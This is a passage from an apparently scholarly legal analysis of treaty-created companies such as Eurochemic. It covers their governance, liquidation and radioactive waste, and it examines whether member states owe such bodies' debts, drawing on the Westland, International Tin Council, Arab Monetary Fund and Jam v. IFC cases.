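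| Public nuclear bodies | France 68, Italy 44, Portugal 6 | 118 |
| Limited company | AB Atomenergi, Sweden 32 | 32 |

Spain joined Eurochemic later. Eurochemic's privileges did not depend on who its shareholders were. France could have let its atomic energy commission sell all 68 of its shares to a private French firm, and Eurochemic would have kept its tax exemptions. The other shareholders could not have stopped the sale, because Article 6 of the statutes barred the general meeting from blocking a transfer within one country if that country's government had approved it. A sale to a buyer in another country normally needed the consent of every government.

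Public owners did have an advantage in using the company's research. All shareholders received its results and could obtain non-exclusive licences for its patents, but they needed the board's permission to pass this knowledge to others. The board could refuse a private shareholder, but it could not stop a government or public institution from sharing the knowledge with a firm that would use it in its own country.

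### Two layers of control

The general meeting and the board ran the company in the usual way. Shareholders had one vote per share, and the meeting elected fifteen directors, who had equal votes. Any shareholder or group with 5 per cent of the shares was entitled to a seat on the board. Ten of the founders qualified alone, but Turkey and Portugal had to combine their shares to qualify.

The Special Group, a committee of representatives of the participating governments, sat above these bodies. It belonged to the European Nuclear Energy Agency, the OEEC body that later became the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Each government had one vote, regardless of its country's shareholding. The table shows how the two layers shared the main decisions.

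| Decision | Approval within the company | Approval by the Special Group |
|---|---|---|
| Change the seat, purpose, voting rules or patent rules | Two-thirds of the capital | Unanimous |
| Make any other change to the statutes | Two-thirds of the capital | Three-quarters |
| Extend the company's life | Two-thirds of the capital | Unanimous |
| Build a large new plant | Two-thirds of the directors voting | Unanimous |
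| Process fuel from a non-participating country | Two-thirds of the directors voting | Unanimous |
| Borrow money | Two-thirds of the directors voting, up to a limit set by two-thirds of the capital | None |
| Dissolve the company | Two-thirds of the capital | None |

Portugal, with 1.5 per cent of the shares, could therefore veto a new plant. Every amendment also required government approval, which avoided the gap in Eurofima's convention, where shareholders alone can make some amendments.

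The Special Group could give orders as well as refuse consent. Under Article 13, a director or shareholder could bring it a problem with the processing of fuel from participating countries, the allocation of recovered material, research spending or the sharing of results. The group could then bind the company by a three-quarters majority. For example, if the company had refused Norwegian fuel because the work was unprofitable, Norway could have asked the group to order the company to accept it. The convention did not require the governments to cover the resulting loss.

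The two layers were less separate in practice than in law. In ten of the twelve countries, the same person signed the convention for the government and the statutes for the shareholder. The arrangement could therefore hardly provide an independent check on the owners, although it did give small countries more influence.

### The order to continue and the rescue

The management concluded that the company had to be wound up. According to Seidl-Hohenveldern, the governments ordered it to continue for political reasons and, after long negotiations, paid in more than their share of the capital to save it from bankruptcy. He gives neither the amounts nor the dates. The order probably came before the plant closed at the end of 1974, since the company had little business left after that.

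The original budget makes the crisis less surprising. The Austrian notes list $12 million for construction, $7 million for the first three years of operation (after deducting $1.5 million in expected income), and $1 million as a reserve. This money was meant to last until early 1965, assuming the plant opened in 1961, but the plant didn't open until 1966.

The convention does not expressly allow governments to order the company to stay open. The Special Group's binding powers covered only the subjects in Article 13, and dissolution was a matter for the general meeting. The governments therefore presumably acted as owners, or through the directors they had proposed. They did not need a majority to prevent dissolution, which required two-thirds of the whole authorised capital, or 267 of the original 400 shares. Germany and the French commission together held 136 shares, so they could have blocked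 it by not voting.

This changed in July 1974, when the company's initial fifteen-year term ended. From then on it needed an extension, which any single government could veto. The company carried on, so the governments must at least have tolerated it.

#### Whether limited liability should survive such an order

The statutes did not oblige the owners to pay for a rescue. The owners had to pay a fifth of the price of their shares at the start and the rest when the general meeting called for it. For Austria, this came to $200,000 and then $800,000. The statutes contain no guarantee by the owners like Eurofima's. They also contain no express limit on the owners' liability like that of the BIS. The owners' liability was instead limited by the company's legal form and Belgian company law.

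Seidl-Hohenveldern infers from the rescue that the governments believed they had more than a moral duty to pay. The payments are weak evidence for this, because owners sometimes pay debts they could legally leave unpaid. In his own examples, the insurer Gerling settled the debts of the German bank Herstatt under public pressure, and the American company Raytheon settled those of its Belgian subsidiary, Badger, under pressure from the OECD. Eurochemic's owners also had practical reasons to avoid the bankruptcy of a company that held radioactive waste.

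The owners' order to continue is a better argument for making them pay. Suppose a company could pay all its debts if it closed today but would lose $3 million a year if it stayed open. Its owners overrule the management and keep it running for two years because closing it would embarrass them. If limited liability then protects them, they get the political benefit and the creditors lose $6 million. Anyone who lent money before the order had no chance to charge for this risk.

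Shareholders often vote to keep a struggling company open, usually in the hope that it will recover, and limited liability would protect them little if every such vote made them liable for its debts. Eurochemic's owners, however, had a purpose of their own that did not depend on recovery, and they overrode the people responsible for the accounts. It would be reasonable to make owners cover the losses that follow an order like theirs, while leaving older debts with the company. Founders could write this rule into the statutes, so that lenders would know in advance which losses the owners would cover.

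Courts have had to make a similar distinction when state-owned companies blame their government for a broken contract. In 1970 the French Supreme Court held that Air France could not use an order from the state, its supervising authority, as an excuse. But the House of Lords excused the Polish state company Rolimpex when Poland banned sugar exports after a bad harvest. Seidl-Hohenveldern notes that the Lords left open whether the result would be different if a government clearly acted only to free its company from a contract. The cases suggest that a company's separate legal personality protects it better when the state is governing the country than when it is managing the company. On the available account, the order to Eurochemic was a decision about the company.

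### Winding up a company that leaves radioactive waste

Article 31 of the statutes sets ordinary rules for liquidation. The general meeting appoints liquidators, and owners with a fifth of the capital can demand an additional one. The liquidators sell the assets, pay the debts, repay the shares and divide any surplus. Radioactive waste does not fit this procedure, because it has no buyer and remains dangerous long after the company is dissolved.

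Article 32 called for an agreement with Belgium on the storage and control of the waste and the possible takeover of the plant. It did not set a price or a deadline, divide the costs or provide for a failure to agree. A government could leave the convention after fifteen years if its country no longer had any shareholders, but Belgium, as the host state, could not leave while the company's seat or plant was on its territory. The Netherlands withdrew in 1975 and Turkey in 1980. Eurochemic's convention did not require departing governments to pay for waste the plant had already produced, whereas Eurofima's holds them to their earlier guarantees.

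The agreement with Belgium entered into force on 30 October 1978, nearly four years after the plant closed. It provided for transferring the site to a Belgian company or public body and set out what Eurochemic owed Belgium. The company remained in existence to treat its waste, and by the end of 1981 it had stored 7,908 drums of bituminised waste. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency presents this work, which continued for ten years after reprocessing ended, as a sign that the participating governments accepted responsibility for the site.

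Belgium at first hoped to reopen the plant for its own needs, and more than 190 employees kept it ready, according to eurochemic.be, a website on the plant's history. In 1984 the government transferred it to a new company, Belgoprocess, which was to take over Eurochemic's obligations, including dismantling. A year later it was clear that the plant would never reopen. In 1986 the government ordered NIRAS, the Belgian radioactive waste agency, to buy all the shares in Belgoprocess, according to eurochemic.be's *Press kit Successful decommissioning*. A Belgian public body thus became responsible for managing the waste from fuel used in several countries' reactors.

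## Whether the member states must pay the company's debts

When an ordinary limited company cannot pay its debts, national company law limits the shareholders' loss to their investment, and the creditors bear the rest. International law has no companies act, so if states found a company by treaty, exclude national law and include no provision on debts, it is unclear whether creditors can claim payment from the states.

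The collapse of two organisations led to claims against their member states. Three of the four states behind the Arab Organization for Industrialization withdrew in 1979, and the International Tin Council stopped paying its banks and brokers in 1985. Arbitrators held the three Arab states liable, along with their organisation, in a case that ended in damages of £385 million. The English courts dismissed every claim against the Tin Council's members. But the arbitrators eventually agreed with the English judges that no general rule of international law requires members to pay an organisation's debts.

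Most of the companies described so far avoid the problem. The BIS's statutes limit liability, and the other three could rely on the company law of their host states. (Eurofima's state guarantee does not cover the company's own debts.) The risk to member states is greatest when a company has no national law to rely on.

### What liability would mean

*The Legal Consequences for Member States of the Non-fulfilment by International Organizations* (1995), a resolution the Institute of International Law adopted in Lisbon, distinguishes concurrent from subsidiary liability. Under concurrent liability, a creditor can claim from either the organisation or its members, while under subsidiary liability it can claim from the members only once the organisation has defaulted.

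How much each member owes is a separate question. Suppose a company fails with 100 million francs of unpaid debt. State A owns 50 per cent of it, State B 30 per cent and State C 20 per cent. The table shows, in millions of francs, the most that creditors could claim from each state and what the creditors would lose if State C refused to pay.

| Rule | From A | From B | From C | Creditors' loss if C refuses |
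|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No member liability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Proportional liability | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Joint and several liability | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under joint and several liability, creditors can recover the whole debt from any one state, though they cannot collect it twice. If A paid everything, it would have to pursue B and C for their shares, so A rather than the creditors would bear the risk that C refuses to pay.

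### Three answers from legal scholars

The jurist Adam argued that the members are liable unless the treaty protects them. Seidl-Hohenveldern sets out his reasoning, which has four steps:

1. A treaty creates the company, so the treaty and general international law together serve as its national law.
2. When a court has to decide whether a company's members owe its debts, it applies the company's national law.
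3. General international law has no rule that limits members' liability.
4. If the treaty has no such rule either, the members are jointly and severally liable, at least when the company cannot pay.

Adam could also cite national law, since several countries have corporate bodies whose members remain liable for the body's debts. A Scottish partnership, for example, is a legal person, but its partners are still liable to its creditors. Adam's text seems to have been more cautious than this summary. He doubted whether states could be liable without fault, and noted that courts should interpret states' obligations narrowly. Lord Justice Nourse, one of the English appeal judges in the tin case, remarked that both sides relied on the text.

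The fourth step is the weak one, because a limit on liability is necessary only if the members would otherwise be liable. In many countries, people who trade together without forming a company are liable as partners, so they need a statute to protect them. Adam would have to show that international law also makes members liable by default, and the lack of a limiting rule does not show this.

Ibrahim Shihata, who later became the World Bank's general counsel, made a similar objection in 1969. He refused to infer unlimited liability from the absence of a limit. He looked at what the founding states intended and how far they had made this known to those dealing with the company. Suppose a treaty has no clause on debts, but every bond the company sells carries a notice that its capital is the buyer's only security. Under Shihata's approach, the buyers would be unlikely to succeed in a claim against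 the states. A supplier might succeed under the same treaty if ministers had assured it that their governments backed the company. His approach seems the fairest of the three, but it is the hardest to apply in advance because a lender has to investigate what the governments said and did.

In 1987 Seidl-Hohenveldern reached the same conclusion as Adam with a different argument. A state that entrusts one of its international obligations to somebody else remains responsible for it, and he thought the owners of a joint enterprise should likewise be responsible for what the enterprise does. The argument works when the obligation was originally the states' own. If three states have promised a fourth to keep a river navigable, they cannot escape the promise by having a company run the locks. But the argument doesn't extend to the company's unpaid bill for steel, because the states never owed that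 money.

He also believed that a body doing commercial work has no international legal personality, so its debts fall on its members. No other member of the Institute's drafting commission accepted this, according to the Institute of International Law's *Yearbook, Volume 66, Part I* (1995). Jean Salmon, another member of the commission, gave the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as counterexamples.

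In a later reply to a questionnaire, printed in the same volume, Seidl-Hohenveldern moved closer to Shihata's view and accepted that the members' liability was only subsidiary. He thought that owners would usually intend to pay in proportion to their contributions, while creditors would insist on joint and several liability, and that which form applied would depend on the circumstances. But he still placed the burden of proof on states that denied all liability. He also thought fairness required members to cover deficits that an organisation incurred "for obvious political ends", as Eurochemic did when its owners ordered it to stay open.

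### Westland and the Arab Organization for Industrialization

Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates founded the Arab Organization for Industrialization by treaty in 1975 to produce weapons. The treaty gave it legal personality and excluded the laws of its member states, according to the English law report *Westland Helicopters Ltd v. Arab Organization for Industrialization* (1994). Ministers from the four states sat on its Higher Committee.

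The organisation agreed with Westland, a British manufacturer, to set up a joint venture to build 250 Lynx helicopters. Before the contracts, the Higher Committee had guaranteed, in a memorandum signed with the British government, that the four states would perform the organisation's commitments.

In 1979, after Egypt made peace with Israel, the three Gulf states withdrew and declared the organisation liquidated, while Egypt continued it under Egyptian legislation. The Independent's *Westland triumphs in pounds 400m battle* describes Egypt as the state that left, which conflicts with the law reports. It also reports that the organisation's assets were in Egypt and that Egypt appropriated them. Westland began legal action in 1980, bringing an arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce against the organisation, all four states and the joint helicopter company. According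 to the commentary *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organization for Industrialization* (2016), no earlier tribunal had needed to decide whether states were responsible for an organisation's wrongful acts.

#### The award of 1984

The arbitrators first had to decide whether they had jurisdiction over the states, which had not signed the arbitration clause. On 5 March 1984 they held that this was "exactly the same" question as whether the states were bound by the organisation's obligations in general.

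The arbitrators looked for the answer in the founding documents, which did not address the question. The documents gave the organisation legal personality, but the arbitrators did not think this excluded the states' liability. They reasoned that, as a general rule, those who engage in economic transactions are liable for the resulting obligations. Since the states had not excluded their liability, outsiders could rely on it. The arbitrators accepted that the liability might be only secondary, so that creditors could not pursue the states while the organisation was performing its contracts.

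Rosalyn Higgins, the English lawyer who reported on the subject to the Institute of International Law, thought this reasoning assumed what it had to prove. The arbitrators had compared the organisation with a partnership, whose members are liable by definition. They had also assumed that the states were doing business, when the dispute was about whether the states or the organisation had done so. Her criticism is sound, and it applies equally to Adam's argument.

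The memorandum with Britain would have been a better basis for the award, because in it the Higher Committee had promised that the states would perform. But the memorandum was not one of the founding documents, and the promise was made to the British government, so Westland would still have had to show that it was entitled to rely on that promise.

#### Egypt leaves the case

A Geneva court removed Egypt from the case on 23 October 1987, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the decision on 19 July 1988. The award remained valid against the other three states.

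These rulings decided only whether the arbitrators had jurisdiction over Egypt, and left open whether Egypt owed Westland anything. In practice, Egypt no longer had to defend the claim, even though it had kept the organisation's assets. The three states that had left without the assets still had to defend it.

#### The awards of 1991 and 1993

A differently composed tribunal decided the question of liability on 21 July 1991. It found that the organisation was a separate legal person and liable for its own contracts. It agreed with the House of Lords' earlier decision in the tin case that no general rule of international law makes members liable. It also held that the lack of an exclusion clause proved nothing by itself.

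The three states lost all the same. The tribunal considered the founding documents together with the states' conduct and found several signs that they had not meant to exclude their liability:

- They had committed large sums to the organisation.
- They had to pay in all the share capital quickly.
- The documents provided for increases in capital.
- No clause excluded the members' responsibility.

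The tribunal thought that together these features encouraged outsiders to trust that the states would keep supporting the organisation. This is essentially Shihata's test. Higgins calls the analysis persuasive in her report to the Institute of International Law, though she discloses that she had acted for Westland at this stage.

The signs are also consistent with limited liability. States that pay a large capital quickly may intend that money to be the creditors' only security, as in an ordinary limited company, which can usually increase its capital too. The award shows how little evidence a tribunal may need to find member states liable for a body's debts when its documents have no clause on liability.

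In 1993 the arbitrators made a further award, setting damages against the organisation, the joint helicopter company and the three Gulf states. The Independent reported the figure as £385 million, more than twice Westland's market value of £180 million, with perhaps £30 million of interest still in question.

To collect the award, Westland turned it into an English judgment and obtained provisional orders against six London banks, according to the case summary *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organisation for Industrialisation*. Such orders require a bank to pay a creditor what it owes the debtor. An Egyptian body then intervened, claiming to be the organisation or its successor under Egyptian law. It defended the Egyptian laws it relied on by arguing that the other states had broken the founding treaty. The judge held that an English court could not decide those issues.

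### The International Tin Council

The International Tin Council was an organisation in London that tried to keep the price of tin stable. Its members were 23 states and the European Economic Community. Its manager bought tin for a reserve, the buffer stock, when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. The Council was not a company, but it traded on a large scale, so its collapse raised the same question of whether members were liable for its debts.

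Under the first tin agreement, in force from 1956, the Council had no power to borrow. The second, in force from 1961, allowed borrowing, but loans secured on tin could not create any obligation for the consuming countries, and other borrowing could not bind any country without its consent (House of Lords, *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia*, 1989). The disputed debts arose under the sixth agreement.

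On 24 October 1985 the International Tin Council announced that it could not pay. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) puts the default at almost £900 million, while a British minister put the gross commitments at more than £800 million in a written answer (Hansard, 1986). The losses threatened the London Metal Exchange. An MP said 13 brokers there were at risk for up to £550 million.

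Britain offered to pay its share if the other members did the same. Talks failed in March 1986 after some producer countries refused the proposed terms, and Britain would not take on the debts alone.

#### The English judgments

The creditors sued the member states in London. They had four main arguments:

- The Council was only a name under which its members traded.
- The Council and its members were both liable, like a Scottish partnership and its partners.
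- International law made members liable unless the treaty clearly excluded it.
- The Council had made its contracts as the members' agent.

In the Court of Appeal, the creditors lost by two votes to one. Lord Justice Kerr found no rule of international law that would let creditors recover from the members in a national court. Lord Justice Ralph Gibson thought English judges should not review dealings between foreign states. Lord Justice Nourse dissented and would have presumed liability where states take a large part in running an organisation, because outsiders cannot know which member was at fault.

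Higgins's reply to Nourse is convincing. A state that votes in an organisation's council acts as part of that council, much as a shareholder does at a general meeting. If control made members liable, it would be unclear whether a state had to pay for a decision it had voted against, or for money that an official had stolen.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed all the appeals on 26 October 1989. Its reasoning rested mainly on English law. A government order of 1972 had given the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate". The judges concluded that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members were not parties to its contracts. Parliament had never incorporated the tin treaty into English law, so the courts could not enforce obligations arising from it. Lord Templeman added that traders deal with a corporation "at their peril" unless they obtain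 security or guarantees from its members.

He also objected that, under joint and several liability, creditors would have recovered everything from Britain, which would then have had to negotiate with 23 other members for their shares. A member that had contributed 1 per cent of the Council's capital might have refused to pay more than 1 per cent of its debts. Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". In his view, the governments should settle the debts in proportion to their contributions to the buffer stock, but only diplomacy could achieve that.

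The judgment is limited as authority on international law. Lord Templeman found no plausible evidence of the rule the creditors relied on, but he also held that an English court could not have enforced such a rule. Higgins found the second holding puzzling, because the creditors were relying on a general rule of international law, not on a right in the unincorporated treaty. The case shows more clearly that a host state's legislation can determine who pays, even when the body is international.

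#### The settlement

The members paid a settlement anyway. By January 1990 the Council had approved a sum of £182.5 million, payable on 30 March, according to Hansard (1990). Britain was to contribute at most £31.79 million, or about 17 per cent of the total.

The creditors accepted slightly more than a third of what they had demanded, according to The Northern Miner's *Metal snips Bougainville on care and maintenance*. The settlement was about a fifth of the £900 million default, but the creditors lost less than that suggests because some held tin they could sell. The states paid after winning in England, so the payment is weak evidence that they had a legal duty to pay. The settlement also ended a related case against the European Community that was still before the European Court of Justice.

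### The resolution of 1995 and the articles of 2011

After studying these cases, the Institute of International Law adopted a resolution in 1995. Under Article 6, states are not liable for an organisation's obligations merely because they are members or because they helped to found it for their own purposes. The resolution applies to organisations with their own international legal personality, so it would cover the BIS but not an ordinary national company like the Moselle GmbH.

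Article 5 lists the exceptions. A state may have to pay because:

- the organisation's own rules require it;
- a general principle of law, such as the one against abuse of rights, requires it in the circumstances;
- the state has given an undertaking to the creditor;
- the organisation acted as the state's agent.

A guarantee like the one in the Westland memorandum might fall under the third exception if Westland could rely on a promise made to its government.

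The resolution separates current law from its recommendations, which are more favourable to creditors. Under Article 9, organisations should make clear who is liable, and failure to do so should be a factor in deciding whether their members are. Under Article 11, if an organisation dissolves and its rules do not provide for outstanding debts, its members should normally be taken to have accepted those debts in proportion to their contributions or capital. Members that left less than a year before the dissolution would still have to pay.

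These recommendations would have covered much of the Westland dispute, because the three Gulf states had declared the organisation liquidated. They are in tension with Article 6, however. Under the existing law, silence about debts does not by itself make members liable while the organisation continues, but under Article 11 it usually would once the organisation dissolves, which is when creditors are most likely to need the money.

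The International Law Commission, which drafts rules for the United Nations, adopted its own articles on the responsibility of international organizations in 2011. The UN General Assembly took note of them that December, according to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, but this did not make them a treaty. Article 1 of the Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) limits them to internationally wrongful acts, meaning breaches of international law. Failing to repay a bank loan governed by English law is normally only a breach of contract, so the articles would not make member states repay the loan.

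They could apply if, for example, a treaty company broke its headquarters agreement with the host state. Under Article 62, the other members would be responsible only if they had accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led it to rely on them. Even then, their responsibility is presumed to be subsidiary. As in Shihata's approach, much depends on what the states led others to believe.

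### Why the tribunals reached different results

The English judges and the Westland arbitrators applied different law. The Lords started from an English order that treated the Council as a corporation, and under English law a corporation's members are not liable for its debts. The arbitrators had no such order. The Arab states had deliberately excluded national law, and so lost the protection that national company law gives shareholders.

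The treaties also differed. The tin agreements dealt with contributions and borrowing in some detail, and Lord Justice Kerr found that everything in the sixth agreement suggested the members were not liable to creditors. The Arab organisation's documents contained large financial commitments but nothing about who would pay if these were not enough. A tribunal using the 1991 approach might therefore have rejected the tin creditors' claims too.

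Consent to arbitration mattered most for Egypt. The tin creditors could sue in the English courts without an arbitration clause, but Westland's claim before the arbitrators depended on one that no state had signed. The 1984 tribunal overcame this problem by treating the states' consent to the clause and their liability for the debts as a single question. The two should be kept separate, because a state can owe money without having agreed to arbitrate, and vice versa.

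### What the founders could have written

The simplest solution is a clause that excludes or limits the members' liability. About sixteen treaties had one by the late 1980s, according to the Institute of International Law. The World Bank's treaty limits a member's liability on its shares to the unpaid part of their issue price. Under the treaty of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, no state is liable for the corporation's debts merely because it is a member. The Asian Development Bank's treaty contains both kinds of clause. After the tin crash, the states in the 1987 natural rubber agreement limited their liability to their contributions to its budget and buffer stock.

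Creditors did not agree to these treaties, but most members of the Institute of International Law's commission thought that publishing a treaty gave creditors sufficient notice. Derek Bowett compared a published treaty to a company's articles of association, which anyone dealing with the company can read. This is reasonable for a bank or a helicopter manufacturer, but much less so for someone whose land the company contaminates, because that person never chose to deal with the company. The Institute does not distinguish between these two kinds of creditor unless the organisation's own rules do, so founders who want to protect accident victims have to provide separately for insurance or a state guarantee.

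An exclusion clause would probably have protected the Gulf states from the 1991 award, but it would have left Westland with a claim against an organisation whose assets were in Egypt. The founders could have dealt with this by requiring departing states to pay their share of existing commitments, and by making whoever kept the assets responsible for the debts attached to them. They could also have specified which states the organisation's arbitration clauses would bind.

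Members can give creditors more security by putting up cash and guarantees in advance. An article from SUNS (1987), a news service on trade and development, argued that the tin crash could have been avoided if the Council had worked through the Common Fund for Commodities, a planned international fund for buffer stocks. The fund would have required a third of the value of forward purchases in cash and government guarantees for the rest, whereas the brokers asked for only 10 per cent in cash. A government unwilling to back a purchase would then have had to refuse before the Council signed the contract.

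## Recognition and immunity in countries outside the treaty

A treaty binds only the states party to it, so a treaty company cannot rely on the treaty for its existence or privileges in other states. Courts in England and the United States have nevertheless allowed a treaty body to sue, because they recognise companies that exist under another country's law. Immunity is harder to keep abroad, and in the United States even a body with statutory immunity can lose it when someone sues over its commercial activity.

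*The Legal Environment*, a lecture from the 1980s on the law of international organisations, calls immunity without a treaty a marginal question. Most organisations work mainly in their member states and usually make special arrangements before working elsewhere. A company that sells to customers around the world would face the question far more often.

### How the Arab Monetary Fund came to exist in England

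In 1976 twenty Arab states and Palestine signed a treaty founding the Arab Monetary Fund, which lends to its members and is based in Abu Dhabi. It is organised much like a company, with share capital, a board and a director-general. The Fund accused its first director-general, Jawad Hashim, of stealing about $50 million. In 1989 it pursued him in the English courts, along with his family and the banks that it said had laundered the money. The banks argued that the Fund did not exist in English law and so could not sue.

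The House of Lords' recent tin judgment had made this argument much stronger, because Parliament had never made the Arab Monetary Fund's treaty part of English law. The Court of Appeal struck out the claim by two votes to one, but the majority thought the result very unsatisfactory and in effect asked Parliament to reverse it.

Bridge, Templeman and colleagues (1991), in *House of Lords Judgment of 21.2.91*, restored the claim by four votes to one. Lord Templeman's reasoning has four steps:

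1. English courts cannot enforce treaties, so the treaty alone did not make the Fund a legal person in England.
2. English courts do recognise companies created by the law of a foreign state that Britain recognises. They had done this for the Dutch West India Company in 1728.
3. The United Arab Emirates had approved the treaty by a federal decree in 1977, and according to expert evidence the decree gave the Fund legal personality there.
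4. The Fund was therefore a foreign corporation and could sue like any other.

The banks objected that all the member states had given the Fund legal personality, so there were 21 Funds and no way to tell which one Hashim had stolen from. Lord Templeman replied that there was only one head office, one board and one director-general. The Fund also had more than $235 million on deposit in London, and that money had to have an owner. The British government had taken a similar view in 1978, when it said it would acknowledge a foreign treaty bank that had legal personality in a member state or in the state of its seat.

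Lord Lowry dissented. He thought the decree had only given legal capacity to a body that the treaty had already created, much as the Crown makes an existing person a peer. A state that creates a corporation can also dissolve it, but the Emirates could not dissolve the Fund. They had also signed an agreement with the Fund that exempted the Fund from tax and sent disputes between them to arbitration, which is how a state deals with an international organisation.

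Lord Lowry's description of the Fund is more accurate, but the majority's result is better. Under Lord Lowry's approach, a treaty body could keep hundreds of millions of dollars in London and have no way to recover the money from a thief.

His concern about control came up again in *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organisation for Industrialisation*, when an Egyptian body claimed to be the organisation. The English judge used international law, rather than Egyptian law, to decide who could speak for the organisation. A member state's law can therefore bring a treaty body into existence for an English court without giving that state control over it.

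### The same Fund in Arizona

The Arab Monetary Fund eventually won about $50 million in England, plus $83.5 million in interest. The Hashims moved to Canada and then to Arizona, where they filed for bankruptcy, mainly to escape this debt. They argued that the Fund had no legal capacity in the United States and could not take part in the case.

In *In Re Hashim* (1995), the Arab Monetary Fund's opponents argued that it could not sue in American courts. They relied on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which gives an international organisation legal capacity and certain immunities once the President has designated it. The United States was not a member of the Fund, and no President had designated it. Judge Case rejected the argument because the Act guarantees designated organisations access to the courts but does not bar others. He accepted the English finding that the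 Fund was a legal person in the Emirates, and American courts generally judge a foreign company's capacity by the law of its home country.

Judge Case also had to consider American sanctions. Libya and Iraq were members of the Fund, and presidential orders restricted payments to them. The Fund could still take part, but he warned that the court might have to examine any payment that could reach those two governments. Sanctions against one owner could delay money owed to the whole company.

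The two cases should make recognition easy for treaty companies incorporated under national law, such as the Moselle company and the BIS. Eurochemic is less straightforward because its legal personality came from the convention itself, but under Lord Templeman's reasoning it would still qualify if Belgian law gave effect to the convention. A company is most at risk if its founders exclude all national law and its host state never makes the treaty part of its own law, because an English court would then have no foreign corporation to recognise.

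### Whether a small company can have personality valid against all states

A company could avoid this dependence on national law if every state had to accept its international personality. In 1949, the International Court of Justice accepted that the United Nations had this status, in its advisory opinion on *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*. Count Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator, had been assassinated in Jerusalem in 1948, and the General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from the government responsible. Israel had not yet joined the UN when the Court gave its opinion.

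The Court held that the UN could bring a claim even against a non-member. It reasoned that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", could create a body with "objective international personality", meaning personality that does not depend on each state's recognition.

This reasoning is hard to apply to a treaty company. None of the main treaty companies had more than fourteen founding states, far short of a majority of the world's states, and their tasks were much narrower than keeping the peace. The American Law Institute's 1986 restatement of US foreign relations law, which Case quotes, says that a state need not recognise the personality of an organisation it does not belong to if the organisation has few members or is a regional one outside the state's own region.

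Some scholars argue more broadly that any organisation with its own organs and tasks has legal personality as a matter of fact, however few members it has. States rarely refuse to deal with an established organisation, which gives this view some support. A 1971 UN legal opinion, described in *The Legal Environment*, went further and suggested that central banks might be able to create an international legal person by agreement among themselves, though it offered this only as a possible new rule of customary law.

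A small commercial company would be unwise to rely on the 1949 opinion, because it would have to persuade each foreign court of a contested theory. An extract from a national company register would usually be enough to prove that it legally exists. International personality would not give the company immunity either. The opinion concerned the UN's capacity to bring claims, not its protection from them.

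### Immunity without a treaty

The immunities in a treaty often apply only in its members' territory. The Arab Monetary Fund's articles, for example, protect its property from seizure only "in the member countries". When the Fund won in the English and American courts, it therefore gained the right to sue, but no protection if somebody sued it.

Some courts have granted organisations immunity without a treaty, usually because states had transferred some of their own functions to those organisations. Italian courts did this too, but only for acts that resembled a state's exercise of sovereign authority. In 1982 Italy's Court of Cassation applied this distinction to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, although its agreement with Italy granted immunity from suit without exceptions. The court treated the organisation's lease of offices as an ordinary commercial transaction, according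 to *The Legal Environment*, and the organisation protested.

A company also cannot count on sharing the immunity of the organisation that founded it. The International Labour Organization had a training centre in Turin with its own legal personality. When the centre wanted to open a London office in 1972, the British Foreign Office said that the centre could not rely on the ILO's privileges because it was a separate legal person. A treaty company that international organisations help to found could have the same problem.

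### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

The leading American case on immunity concerns the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment. The IFC is based in Washington, and the United States is a member. It lent $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power, an Indian company building a coal-fired power station. The loan agreement required the company to follow an environmental and social plan. According to *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), a case note in the American Journal of International Law, the IFC's own ombudsman found that the company had broken these terms and that the IFC had not supervised it properly.

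Local farmers and fishermen said the plant had polluted their land, air and water. The IFC had immunity in India, so in 2015 they sued it in Washington.

#### What the Supreme Court decided

The 1945 Act gives designated organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. In 1945, foreign governments had almost complete immunity in American courts. In 1952 the State Department adopted a narrower rule, which protected governments' sovereign acts but not their commercial ones, and Congress wrote this rule into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The parties disagreed about whether the 1945 Act had fixed organisations' immunity permanently or let it change along with that of governments.

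On 27 February 2019 the Supreme Court ruled against the IFC by seven votes to one. Justice Kavanaugh did not take part. Chief Justice Roberts read "same" to mean that the two immunities stay equal over time. When a law refers to a general subject, courts normally apply the law on that subject as it stands when the case arises. The government had long read the Act this way too.

Justice Breyer dissented. Congress had passed the Act to encourage organisations to settle in the United States, and he feared that the ruling would expose the main work of bodies like the IFC to lawsuits, because lending is arguably commercial. The majority answered that the Act sets only a default and that an organisation's charter can provide for more immunity. The charter of the International Monetary Fund does so, and Congress has given it effect in American law. A treaty company can use this solution only if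 the United States joins its treaty or makes a separate agreement with it.

#### Why the claimants still lost

A foreign government loses its immunity under the 1976 Act only if the claim is "based upon" commercial activity with a specified connection to the United States. The case went back to the lower courts on this question, and the farmers and fishermen lost again.

*Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (Rogers and Randolph, 2021) explains the appeal court's decision. A court has to identify the core of a lawsuit. In 2015, the Supreme Court considered the case of an American who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. It found that the claim was based on the accident in Austria, because the sale was harmless in itself. The appeal court reasoned similarly that the IFC's payments would not have been wrong if the power station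 had not caused harm in India.

The claimants had argued that the court should look only at the IFC's own conduct, which took place in Washington. Rogers and Randolph rejected this argument because the complaint was about how another company had built and run the plant. The claimants then asked the Supreme Court to review the test, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Jam v. IFC* describes, but the Court declined in 2022.

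The claimants therefore had no court that would hear their case against the IFC, in India or the United States. This seems a poor outcome, given that the IFC's own ombudsman had criticised its supervision. EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* had predicted in its title that the Supreme Court's ruling would not lead to even "a Trickle" of lawsuits.

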